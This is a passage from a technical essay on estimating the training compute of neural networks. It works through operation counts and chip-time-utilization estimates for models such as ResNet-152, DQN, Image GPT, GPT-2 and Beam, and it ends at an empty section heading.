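Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, distinguish between "model FLOPs", which one forward and backward pass require, and "hardware FLOPs", which the chips actually carry out, including any recomputation. In their runs, recomputing all activations added 30–40% to the training time. They avoided most of this extra time by recomputing only the parts of the attention layers that use a lot of memory but little arithmetic. By their count, this adds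 2.7% to the operations for GPT-3.

Estimators normally count only the required operations, which *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) calls "algorithmic FLOPs", and leave out those repeated to save memory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also excludes this recomputation. Including it would give the same model a higher training compute on chips with less memory. The choice makes little difference for networks from before 2016, because Chen and colleagues described recomputation as not widely known and knew of only some specific uses. For later models, an estimate based on chips and hours can include repeated operations that a count based on the architecture leaves out.

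### Counting examples: ResNet-152

A paper may give the number of examples processed in either of two forms:

examples processed = examples in the training set × epochs

examples processed = training steps × batch size

A step is one update of the weights. The second form doesn't require the dataset size or the number of epochs, but the batch size must be the total across all chips. If a paper gives the batch size per chip, the estimator has to multiply it by the number of chips that processed separate batches.

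*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) gives a batch size of 256 and up to 600,000 steps for ResNet-152, which makes 153.6 million images processed. OpenAI's worked example in *AI and Compute* reaches the same total with 1.2 million images and 128 epochs. The training set had 1.28 million images, so the run was 120 epochs long. OpenAI probably calculated the epochs from the step count, using a rounded dataset size. The rounding cancels out in OpenAI's total, but multiplying its 128 epochs by the correct 1.28 million images overstates the number processed by 7%.

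He and colleagues put one forward pass at 11.3 billion "FLOPs", which they define as multiply-adds. The total is

11.3 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 153.6 × 10^6 = 1.04 × 10^19 FLOP

or 0.12 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI used 11.4 billion multiply-adds and also arrived at about 1.0 × 10^19. This is an upper limit on the run, because He and colleagues wrote "up to" 600,000 steps for all their networks and did not say when this one stopped.

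Image preparation can also cause errors in the estimate. The training code resized each photograph so that its shorter side was between 256 and 480 pixels, then cut out a random 224 × 224 square. Only the square went into the network, so the operation count should use 224. Cutting a different square in each epoch varies the training data but doesn't add examples to the count. The paper's best-known result, an error rate of 3.57%, came from several networks combined, so it took more compute than ResNet-152 alone.

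### Sequences and encoder-decoder models

Training data for language models is usually counted in tokens, so a batch size given in sequences has to be multiplied by the sequence length. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained most of their models for 250,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 131 billion tokens in total. Their dataset had only 23 billion tokens, so training went through it nearly six times. Using the dataset size as the number of training tokens would therefore underestimate the compute almost sixfold.

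Some networks run one part on every item in a sequence and another part only once, at the end. Epoch AI's guide multiplies the operations in the repeated part by the average sequence length, then adds the operations in the part that runs once.

Translation systems and some language models have two halves, an encoder that reads the input text and a decoder that writes the output, so each token passes through only about half of the weights. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper on Google's T5 models, notes that a model with L layers in each half has about as many parameters as a single stack of 2L layers but takes about as much compute to run as a stack of L layers. The appendix on compute in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, therefore uses 3 FLOP per parameter per token for T5, half the usual 6.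 For the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters and a trillion tokens, this gives 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP.

The halving is right only if the token count includes both input and output. Suppose a translation paper reports a billion tokens of source text and the translations are about as long. The encoder then processes a billion tokens and the decoder another billion, so the model needs the full 6 FLOP per parameter for each source token. Halving the rule while counting only the source text gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of two.

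### Six operations per parameter per token

For most other language models, the whole calculation reduces to one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

Each weight takes part in one multiply-add per token in the forward pass (2 FLOP) and two in the backward pass (4 FLOP), for a total of 6 FLOP per weight per token. This rule works because a Transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models, consists almost entirely of fully connected layers that process every token once.

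Kaplan and colleagues counted the weights in a standard Transformer of width d, where d numbers represent each token. Each layer has four d × d attention matrices (for queries, keys, values and output) and two d × 4d matrices in the fully connected part that follows. That makes 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights per layer. With 24 layers and a width of 1,024, the model has 302 million weights and needs 1.8 × 10^9 FLOP per token of training.

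The rule also helps find misprints quickly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's Chinchilla model, has a table of the best model size and number of tokens for a given amount of compute. One row has 10 billion parameters, 219.5 billion tokens and 1.32 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the rule. Another has 175 billion parameters, 12 trillion tokens and 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule gives 1.26 × 10^25, so the printed exponent is evidently one too low.

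### When the rule misleads

Papers differ on whether to count a language model's two vocabulary matrices, the embedding table at the input and the output matrix. Only the output matrix requires arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues leave both out of the parameter count, while the Chinchilla paper includes embeddings. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) leaves out the input table but keeps the output matrix. The Beam report does the same and counts only the parameters active for each token. This last method follows the arithmetic most closely. In models that use one matrix for both input and output, the total parameter count is already correct.

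For large models, it hardly matters how an estimator counts the vocabulary matrices. GPT-3's output matrix holds roughly 0.6 billion of its 175 billion parameters. The choice matters more for small models. One of Kaplan and colleagues' smallest has two layers of width 128 and a vocabulary of 50,257. In the forward pass, its layers need 0.8 million FLOP per token and its output matrix needs 12.9 million, so a parameter count without the vocabulary misses 94% of that compute. Counting both vocabulary matrices overstates the compute. In the small models of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), the two matrices hold between 15% and 67% of all parameters.

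The rule is good for models with billions of parameters but doubtful below a few hundred million, where many older language models are. The Chinchilla paper seems to support it for small models too, because it compares a detailed operation count with the rule for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and finds ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. However, the detailed count evidently leaves out the vocabulary matrices, which the paper lists as included, since the attention and fully connected layers alone reproduce all six ratios with sequences of 2,048 tokens. Adding the output matrix, with the paper's vocabulary of 32,000, raises the ratio for the smallest model from 1.03 to about 1.3. Adding the input table as well, which the paper's list treats as a full matrix multiplication, raises it to about 1.6. For the largest model, adding both only raises the ratio from 0.99 to 1.03.

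These differences in counting also affected a well-known disagreement over how best to use compute. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that with ten times as much compute, the best model would have about 5.4 times as many parameters. Projections in the Chinchilla paper imply about three times as many. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) contrasts the two ways of counting parameters and compute, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes ignoring the embeddings as one of the main reasons for the gap. Leaving out embeddings lowers the parameter count of small models by a much larger fraction than that of large ones, which changes the slope of any trend fitted to both.

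Long texts cause a separate error because the attention layers compare tokens with each other without using any weights. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a formula from Google's PaLM model that adds 12 × layers × width × sequence length to the FLOP per token. As a fraction of the rule's estimate, this addition is the sequence length divided by six times the width. For GPT-3, with sequences of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, it is 2.8%. A model of width 4,096 would need 8% more compute with the same sequences and 133% more with sequences of 32,768 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' term for these comparisons is half as large, which is right if the software skips comparisons with later tokens. Most older language models used short sequences, so for them the vocabulary is usually the larger source of error.

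The rule also fails for a model that reuses the same weights in several layers, because each weight then accounts for six operations per token in every layer that uses it.

### DQN, a network without a fixed dataset

DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing network, learned from its own games, so it had no fixed dataset size to multiply by the number of epochs. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) describes how the program stored its recent experience in a memory. After each move, it drew 32 stored examples at random and updated the weights. The number of examples processed is therefore updates × 32, even when the program drew the same example more than once.

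OpenAI assumed 5 million updates, which makes 160 million examples, and 2.5 million multiply-adds per forward pass:

2.5 × 10^6 × 2 × 3 × 160 × 10^6 = 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP

The printed total, 2.3 × 10^15, is only trivially different. The number of updates is less certain. Mnih and colleagues trained on 10 million frames and made one update per move, but in most games the program chose a move only on every fourth frame. There were 2.5 million updates if the 10 million frames include the skipped ones, and 10 million if they don't. OpenAI's figure of 5 million lies between the two and equals 100 of the paper's "epochs", which are blocks of 50,000 updates rather than passes through a dataset.

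The factor of three also leaves out some of DQN's forward passes. In ordinary training the targets come with the data, but DQN has to calculate them. For each of the 32 examples, it does this by running the network on the screen that followed the move, which adds one forward pass per example. It also runs the network once per move to choose the move, except when it picks one at random.

Correcting the number of input channels to four raises the forward pass to 2.97 million multiply-adds. However, more than half of these are in the first layer, which passes no errors back, and accounting for this lowers the estimate for the backward pass.

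| Work per example | Multiply-adds (millions) |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2.97 |
| Calculating the weight changes | 2.97 |
| Passing errors back | 1.33 |
| Forward pass for the target | 2.97 |
| Choosing a move (one pass per 32 examples) | 0.09 |
| Total | 10.3 |

With 160 million examples, this comes to 3.3 × 10^15 FLOP, about 40% more than OpenAI's figure. The difference is within the factor of two to three that OpenAI aimed for, and smaller than the uncertainty about the number of updates.

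Choosing moves adds only 1% because DQN processes 32 examples for every move it makes. In a system that plays many moves per update, playing could take more compute than learning, and an estimate based only on updates would then miss most of the total. The estimate here also excludes the game emulator. Mnih and colleagues write that running it takes much less computation than choosing a move, so leaving it out has little effect here, though it might matter for a system that learns in a detailed physical simulation. The estimate covers one game, but Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of seven games, so the results in the paper took about seven times as much compute.

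## Estimating compute from chips, time and utilization

Some papers describe a network too loosely for anyone to count its operations, but do say which chips trained it and for how long. The hardware route turns those facts into a total:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

The number of chips and the training time usually come from the paper, the peak speed comes from the chip maker's data sheet, and the utilization is usually an assumption.

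### Chip-days

The number of chips times the number of days gives chip-days, or GPU-days if the chips are GPUs. Four GPUs running for five days make 20 GPU-days. Some papers give only this product, but the calculation can be done without knowing the two numbers separately.

If the number of chips changed during the run, total chip-hours are the sum of each phase's chips multiplied by its hours. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a history of neural networks in astronomy, quotes Google's account of training its PaLM model. Google used 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 of them for another 336, for a total of 8.4 million chip-hours. Multiplying the larger number of chips by all 1,536 hours would give 9.4 million, which is 12% too high. Google's hours also include some downtime and repeated steps, which didn't contribute to the final model.

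Durations in older papers can be vague. *Xception* (2016), a paper on an image network, reports that each network trained on 60 NVIDIA K80 GPUs. The runs on the ImageNet photographs took about three days each, and the runs on JFT, a much larger Google dataset, took "over one month each". The paper also mentions a period of over three months, but that is how long full convergence would have taken, and the runs stopped well before it. OpenAI used 30 days for a JFT run in *AI and Compute*, with a peak speed of 8.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s and its usual utilization of 33%:

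60 × 30 × 86,400 × 8.5 × 10^12 × 0.33 = 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP

The printed figure is 4.5 × 10^20, a trivial difference. Thirty days is the shortest reading of "over one month", so this assumption is more likely to make the estimate too low than too high.

### What counts as a chip

The number of chips in the Xception run is uncertain because "60 K80 GPUs" could mean 60 boards or 60 processors on 30 boards. Each K80 board has two processors, which software lists as separate GPUs and cloud companies have rented out individually. The peak of roughly 8.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s is for the whole board, so the estimate falls to 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP if the run used 30 boards.

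Other papers spell this out. *Omnivore* (2016), a paper on training networks across several machines, used a cloud computer with "a single Grid K520 GPU" and explained that this was 1,536 of the 3,072 cores on a K520 board. The same question comes up with newer hardware, such as the AMD chips in the American supercomputer Frontier, which each consist of two dies. *Democratizing AI* (2025), a paper on training language models on supercomputers, gives the peak speed per die, 191.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Either unit works as long as the count and the peak speed refer to the same one.

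TPUs, Google's own AI chips, are the hardest case because "a TPU" can mean a core, a chip or a four-chip device. A TPU v3 chip has two cores, and the smallest device that Google's cloud rents out is called a v3-8 after its eight cores. The usual peak of 123 × 10^12 FLOP/s is for one chip. The methods page for Epoch AI's database has an example with "a cluster of 128 TPUv3 instances for two days". The total given is 256 chip-days, which is one chip per instance. It would be 1,024 chip-days if each instance were a v3-8 and 128 if each were a core, so the readings differ by up to a factor of eight.

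*Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions from training AI models, uses full device names such as "v3-8" and "v4-128" to identify the chip generation and therefore its peak speed. In these generations, the number after the hyphen is the number of cores, with two per chip, so a v4-128 has 64 chips.

### Peak speed and number format

According to Epoch AI's guide, NVIDIA calculates a GPU's 32-bit peak as the number of cores times the clock speed times two, because each core can do a multiply-add, which counts as two operations, in every clock cycle. *Omnivore* omits the factor of two and gives the K520 processor's peak as 1,536 × 800 MHz = 1.23 × 10^12 FLOP/s. By NVIDIA's definition, the peak is 2.46 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Using the lower number in the hardware formula would halve the compute estimate, and utilization measured against it would be overstated by a factor of two.

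For ordinary processors (CPUs), the last factor is larger. *Omnivore* calculates 8 cores × 2.9 GHz × 32 = 0.74 × 10^12 FLOP/s for one of its machines. The 32 comes from instructions that work on eight numbers at a time. Software that handles one number at a time gets a small fraction of this peak, which may be one reason OpenAI assumes lower utilization for CPUs than for GPUs.

The number format often matters more than anything else on the data sheet. A chip can process 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones, and since 2017 NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have also had tensor cores, units built only for multiplying matrices. The V100, a common training chip between 2018 and 2020, has three relevant peaks:

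| Arithmetic on a V100 | Peak speed (10^12 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 15.7 |
| 16-bit without tensor cores | about 28 to 31, depending on the version |
| 16-bit with tensor cores | 125 |

Knowing that a run used 16-bit numbers is therefore not enough to determine the chip's peak speed. *Astronomia ex machina* gives the V100's half-precision speed as 28 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is the specification without tensor cores, while Epoch AI uses 125 × 10^12, the specification with them. Tensor cores reach their full speed only if the layers have suitable sizes, such as multiples of eight. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on one V100. Its paper doesn't state the number format or whether the run used tensor cores, and Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four.

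The 16-bit peak speeds with and without tensor cores are easy to mix up. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* includes code for calculating utilization that lists the tensor-core peaks for NVIDIA's A100 and H100, but the peak without tensor cores for the RTX 3090, a gaming card. The code would therefore overstate the utilization of a run on the RTX 3090. Data sheets for recent chips also list a peak twice as high for "sparse" matrices, in which half the numbers are zero and the chip skips them. Epoch AI advises ignoring this higher peak for training.

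### Image GPT

Epoch AI's standard example of the hardware route is Image GPT, a Transformer that OpenAI trained in 2020 to predict images one pixel at a time. OpenAI's *Image GPT*, a web page about the project, says that a version called iGPT-L trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days. Neither the page nor the paper states the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, because a large company had trained the model recently. For utilization it took 30%, the bottom of its usual range, since tensor cores are hard to use fully:

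2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

If the run used 32-bit numbers instead, the same calculation gives

2,500 × 86,400 × 15.7 × 10^12 × 0.3 = 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP

The assumed number format alone can change the estimate by a factor of eight. With 16-bit arithmetic but no tensor cores, the estimate is about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Lowering the assumed utilization from 40% to 30% allows for tensor cores performing slightly below their potential, but not for a training run that didn't use them at all.

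In this case it is possible to check the result by counting operations. Chen, Radford and colleagues, in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, describe iGPT-L as a Transformer with 48 layers and a width of 1,536, which makes 12 × 1,536² × 48 = 1.36 billion weights. That matches the 1,362 million parameters in their table (the text has "1.4M", a misprint). Training took a million steps with 128 images each. They trained one version on images of 32 × 32 pixels and another on 48 × 48, and each pixel is one token. Six operations per parameter per token, plus the comparisons in the attention layers, give the following totals:

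| Image size | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) | Utilization if 32-bit | Utilization if 16-bit with tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1.3 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 35% | 4% |
| 48 × 48 | 2.9 × 10^11 | 3.0 × 10^21 | 89% | 11% |

The utilization columns show each total as a share of what 2,500 V100-days at full speed would deliver. OpenAI's page does not specify which version the 2,500 days refer to, but Epoch AI's estimate is too high for both, by a factor of 2.7 for the 48 × 48 version and nearly 7 for the 32 × 32 version. For the 32 × 32 version, 32-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization would explain the numbers well. The 48 × 48 version would need 89% utilization in 32-bit arithmetic, which is implausibly high, so the run probably used 16-bit numbers and gained little speed from the tensor cores.

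The model may also never have trained on V100s. Chen and colleagues mention 2,048 TPU cores among their resources, and OpenAI gives the V100-days in a comparison with another model, so the figure may be a conversion from TPU time. It may also cover more than one run, because the team tried several learning rates. I am not confident in any single explanation, but the operation count doesn't depend on them.

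### Why chips run below their peak

A chip can only multiply numbers that have reached its arithmetic units, and fetching them from memory is often slower than multiplying them. Matrix multiplications use each number many times once it has been fetched, but steps such as normalization use it only once or twice, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of those steps. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, a 2021 paper from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft, reports that merging several small steps into one to reduce memory access raised the speed of a GPT-3-sized model from 113 to 135 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU, without changing the model.

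Even a single large matrix multiplication falls short of the advertised speed. *Democratizing AI* measured at most 280 × 10^12 FLOP/s on an A100, which is 90% of its 312 × 10^12 peak, and at most 65% of the peak on one of Frontier's AMD dies. It cites NVIDIA's own figure of 82% for the newer GH200. These figures are for one operation under good conditions, so a whole training run will reach a lower percentage of the peak.

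When several chips are used, they spend some of the time exchanging data. They are also idle for part of the time if they form a pipeline, in which each chip holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. The later chips are idle at the start of a batch, and the earlier ones at the end. Splitting the batch into smaller pieces reduces this idle time. With p stages and m pieces, the Megatron-LM paper puts it at (p − 1)/m of the ideal computing time. Eight stages and eight pieces give a ratio of 7/8, so the chips are idle for nearly half the total time. With 64 pieces, the ratio falls to 11%.

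The same paper compares its method with ZeRO-3, another way of dividing a model among GPUs, on a model the size of GPT-3. With ZeRO-3 and a fixed total batch size, each GPU ran at 46% of its peak when 384 were used, but at only 14% when 1,536 were used. With the paper's own method, the rate fell only from 49% to 45%. An estimator who knew the model, the chip and the number of GPUs, but not the software, could still be wrong by a factor of three.

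### Model utilization and hardware utilization

Published utilization rates don't all count the same operations. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM separated two measures that most later papers on large language models have adopted. Model utilization counts only the required operations, while hardware utilization includes those repeated to save memory. For a language model,

model utilization = tokens per second × required FLOP per token / (number of chips × peak speed)

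The hardware route needs model utilization, because training compute leaves out repeated operations.

Korthikanti and colleagues measured both on A100s. Their method, which recomputes only a few operations that take little compute, gave a model utilization of 51.4% and a hardware utilization of 52.8% for a model the size of GPT-3. Recomputing all activations instead increased the time per training step from 13.75 to 18.13 seconds. Model utilization must then have been about 39%, while hardware utilization was still around 52% because the chips were doing about a third more work per step.

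The Megatron-LM paper reports 43–52% of peak for models from 1.7 billion to a trillion parameters. Its formula counts a recomputed forward pass, so these figures are hardware utilization. Model utilization, which excludes the recomputation, is about 32–39%. Epoch AI's guide lists the 43–52% among its evidence without making this correction. The paper also projects that training GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s at 140 × 10^12 FLOP/s each would take 34 days. That is 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third more than the 3.15 × 10^23 that the six-operations rule gives for the same model and data, because it includes the recomputation.

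Monitoring software uses "GPU utilization" in another sense, usually the share of time in which the GPU is doing something. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this number can stay high while model utilization drops, because a chip waiting for its memory still counts as busy. A reported GPU utilization of 95% is therefore not the number that the hardware route needs. *TBD* (2018), a set of benchmarks for training neural networks, separately measures how much of the time the GPU is active and what share of its 32-bit peak it reaches during that time. An estimator working from calendar days has to multiply the two figures. For example, a GPU that is active for 80% of a run and reaches half its peak while active has an overall utilization of 40%.

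### What rates people assume and measure

Unless it had better information, OpenAI assumed a utilization of 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, based on its own experience. It made an exception for *Deep Speech 2* (2015), a speech-recognition system, and used 50%. Amodei, who co-wrote *AI and Compute*, was also the first author of the Deep Speech 2 paper, so the higher rate probably comes from direct knowledge. At 50%, 16 GPUs, each with a peak of 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, perform 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP in five days. OpenAI also counted the operations and got about 2.6 × 10^19, which would mean a utilization of 63%. The usual 33% would have given 1.4 × 10^19, a little over half the count.

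Epoch AI's guide suggests assuming 30% utilization for large language models and 40% for other networks, on the reasoning that small models need less communication between chips. Its database page gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. The guide also cites a draft report on AI timelines that guesses 25% for big projects that try to optimize and 10% for people who don't try hard. The 10% figure may be relevant to small academic groups, since most of the few PhD students Epoch AI asked had made no effort to speed up their training runs.

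Hobbhahn tried to replace such guesses with measurements. He trained 13 image networks on a single P100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2016, and found utilization between 0.30 and 0.75 for most of them. The exceptions were MobileNet and EfficientNet, at about 0.04. He suspected that NVIDIA's profiler, which made other counting errors in the same tests, had missed operations in a type of layer that both networks use.

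I think the profiler can't be the whole explanation, because one of Hobbhahn's four methods didn't use its count and still gave low rates for these two networks. That method took the forward pass from a layer-based program and multiplied it by three. The networks' layers do little arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory, so a very low utilization is plausible. If it is correct, the standard 33% would be far too high for efficient image networks.

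Two details of the experiment affect how far the other results carry over. Hobbhahn measured the time the GPU spent computing, so delays elsewhere in the computer may not show up, and a single GPU has no others to wait for. Rates for a real run, measured over calendar days, should be lower. The number format is also unclear. He counted each multiply-add as one operation, although the peak speed counts it as two, and argued that this cancels out because PyTorch automatically switches to 16-bit numbers, which doubles the peak. But PyTorch normally switches only if the user turns the feature on. If the runs stayed in 32-bit, the range of 0.30 to 0.75 becomes 0.6 to 1.5. A rate above 1 would be surprising, but it is possible in theory because some convolution software does fewer multiplications than the standard formula counts.

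The best evidence for large models from 2018 to 2020 comes from the companies that trained them. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, published measured speeds for several of Google's models, along with OpenAI's own measurement for GPT-3. Dividing by the peaks they list gives these rates:

| Model | Chip | Measured speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | Peak | Utilization |
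|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Big) | P100 | 6.7 | 19 | 35% |
| Transformer (Big) | TPU v2 | 28.8 | 46 | 63% |
| Transformer (Big) | TPU v3 | 61 | 123 | 50% |
| T5 | TPU v3 | 45.6 | 123 | 37% |
| Meena | TPU v3 | 42.3 | 123 | 34% |
| GShard-600B | TPU v3 | 48.0 | 123 | 39% |
| Switch Transformer | TPU v3 | 34.4 | 123 | 28% |
| GPT-3 | V100 | 24.6 | 125 | 20% |

The first three rows describe the same translation model, whose utilization ranges from 35% to 63% depending on the chip. Part of that spread may come from the number format, because the P100's peak of 19 is for 16-bit numbers. If the run used 32-bit numbers, its utilization was about 70%.

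Patterson and colleagues give GPT-3's utilization as 20%, well below what most people would have assumed. Using OpenAI's standard 33% in the hardware estimate would overstate GPT-3's compute by a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI's guide cites the same data but gives the rate as 25%, perhaps because someone mistook the 24.6 in the table for a percentage.

### A recent run with enough detail to check

Even with newer chips and software, 30% is not a safe minimum for utilization. The AI company Reflection trained its language model Beam in 2026 on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives all the figures required for both estimation methods. The model has 23.4 billion active parameters and processed 23.8 trillion tokens in pretraining. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

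For the hardware route, the run lasted 21.9 days and each GPU has a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At full speed the whole cluster would have done 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time. How close the estimate gets depends on what the estimator knows about the run:

| Utilization used | Estimate (FLOP) | Compared with the operation count |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, a common assumption | 7.8 × 10^24 | 2.3 times as high |
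| 21%, the reported rate at steady speed | 5.5 × 10^24 | 64% higher |
| 18%, the reported average over all steps | 4.7 × 10^24 | 41% higher |
| 18%, for the 77% of the time that was productive | 3.6 × 10^24 | 9% higher |

An outsider is least likely to make the last correction. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that the final model kept. The cluster spent 1.7 days on other work, and the run recovered from interruptions 103 times. A typical restart took about an hour, most of it spent getting back to full speed. Rounding in the 18% accounts for a few points of the remaining 9%. Recomputing activations accounts for none of it, because the run did not do that.

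Utilization was even lower in the next phase of training, which used longer texts. It was 13.7% with sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with sequences of 512,000. Reflection's formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers. These comparisons made up about 2% of the operations in pretraining but should make up a larger share with long texts, so the true rates were probably somewhat higher.

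Measurements taken during a run can reduce the error considerably. In a 2026 experiment on a machine with two V100s, a program estimated the operations in language-model training runs by monitoring the GPUs from outside, mainly through their power use. Its median error was 10.4%, rising to about 25% when the experimenter altered the runs to mislead it. The program first had to learn from runs with known operation counts on the same machine. That isn't possible for a model trained years ago on hardware nobody was monitoring.

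## Filling in what the paper leaves out

Both methods depend on facts that many papers omit. Of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database, 22% have an entry for the number of epochs, 7% for batch size, 32% for chip type, 23% for the number of chips and 15% for training time. Even so, 38% have a figure for training compute. Some developers published the total themselves, and an empty field can also mean that nobody has looked the value up, but many of these totals probably rest on at least one value that someone inferred or guessed.

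### Where to look first

The best remedy is to derive the missing value from other numbers in the same paper, because this adds hardly any assumptions. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), did this for language models whose papers gave no number of epochs:

epochs = sequence length × batch size × training steps / tokens in the dataset

The formula gives 5.7 epochs for Kaplan and colleagues' models, which processed 131 billion tokens from a dataset of 23 billion. It assumes that every sequence is full. Some papers, such as those on the open models GPT-Neo and Pythia, report the tokens processed in training rather than the size of the dataset. Multiplying that number by the number of epochs would count the repeats twice, so Ho and colleagues adjusted for this.

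If the paper doesn't give enough numbers, the next place to look is the released code. Its settings files often contain the batch size and number of steps, but the developers may have changed them after the published run. Authors can settle such doubts. OpenAI confirmed most of its 2018 estimates with them, though some couldn't publicly reveal the missing details. If a paper is much older, its authors may not remember them.

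Later papers often describe earlier models for comparison. These descriptions are useful when the writers had inside knowledge, but they can also repeat a guess without giving its source. If later papers don't supply a missing value, an estimator has to borrow one from similar models of the same period. Ho and colleagues did this for some parameter counts when a paper followed a known design without stating the model's size. If no similar model is suitable, the estimator can only work out the lowest and highest plausible values.

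An estimator should also record which values are inferred, because readers may later mistake them for measurements. For example, Epoch AI's guide to its database lists the utilization of Meta's language model Llama 2 70B as 0.4191975017. This is exactly 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP divided by what the reported 1,720,320 GPU-hours would deliver at a peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The model's notes give an operation count of 8.4 × 10^23 and a hardware estimate of 7.7 × 10^23, and 8.1 × 10^23 is about halfway between them. The hardware estimate assumed 40% utilization, so the listed rate is partly based on an assumed one. The operation count alone gives a utilization of 43.5%.

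### How many epochs did GPT-2 train for?

The largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI reported that the training dataset, WebText, contains 40 GB of text, but not how many times training went through it. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, assumes four bytes per token, which makes WebText about 10 billion tokens. A single pass would then take 6 × 1.5 × 10^9 × 10^10 = 9 × 10^19 FLOP.

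GPT-2 was probably trained for more than one epoch, since most developers at the time trained for many. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) lists 100 epochs for the original GPT, 40 for BERT and 70 to 120 for Sparse Transformer. For GPT-2 it lists "Not reported (20 or 100)" and doesn't explain either number. It also gives the number of tokens processed per parameter, which is 106 for 20 epochs and 530 for 100. Since GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, both figures imply a dataset of about 8 billion tokens.

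Thomas calculated about 42 epochs, using data from someone else's report on training a similar model. The figure of 60 in that report doesn't conflict with this, because it is the number of passes through a different dataset that would match OpenAI's amount of training. Thomas calls both figures shaky.

The blogger dynomight collected four estimates of GPT-2's total compute, from 1.9 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and settled on roughly 10^21. The lowest assumes one pass over the data, which by the six-operations rule implies a dataset of 21 billion tokens, twice Thomas's figure. Two of the four are 2.5 × 10^21. One comes from Sevilla and colleagues' dataset. The other doesn't corroborate it, because it is the compute for a different model of about the same size, which DeepMind trained on far more text.

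Hardware provides a better check. A model card for GPT-2 on Microsoft Azure puts the training of the largest version on 256 TPU v3 cores, for an undisclosed time. Wikipedia's article *GPT-2* cites Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, for the statement that the run took 168 hours on 32 TPU v3 chips. Thirty-two chips would have only 64 cores. However, 32 of Google's eight-core devices have exactly 256, so the "chips" were probably devices with four chips each. At full speed, those 128 chips would have delivered

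128 × 168 × 3,600 × 123 × 10^12 = 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The table shows how much of that each assumption would require.

| Assumption | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) | Utilization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through 10 billion tokens | 1.0 × 10^10 | 9.0 × 10^19 | 1% |
| 20 epochs of 8 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 15% |
| Sevilla and colleagues' total | 2.8 × 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 26% |
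| 42 epochs of 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^11 | 3.8 × 10^21 | 40% |
| 100 epochs of 8 billion tokens | 8.0 × 10^11 | 7.2 × 10^21 | 76% |

Patterson and colleagues' figures for Google's larger models on TPU v3 chips give utilization rates of 28% to 39%. If GPT-2's utilization was in the same range, its training run took between 2.7 × 10^21 and 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or 30 to 41 passes through 10 billion tokens. That makes 100 epochs very unlikely and 20 somewhat low.

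The duration is the weak point because it rests on one person's statement. If Karpathy meant 32 single chips, the same utilization rates would give only 7 to 10 epochs. One of dynomight's four estimates assumes the run took two days on 256 chips, but dynomight notes that the people who say so offer no evidence.

A compute estimate can be about right even when its inputs are wrong. Epoch AI's spreadsheet reportedly once listed 3 billion tokens and 100 epochs for GPT-2. The model's 40 gigabytes of English training text is well over 3 billion tokens, and 100 epochs is probably too many, but together the two figures give 300 billion tokens processed and 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is plausible. Correcting the dataset size but keeping the 100 epochs would make the estimate worse.

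### Borrowing an epoch count for GoogLeNet

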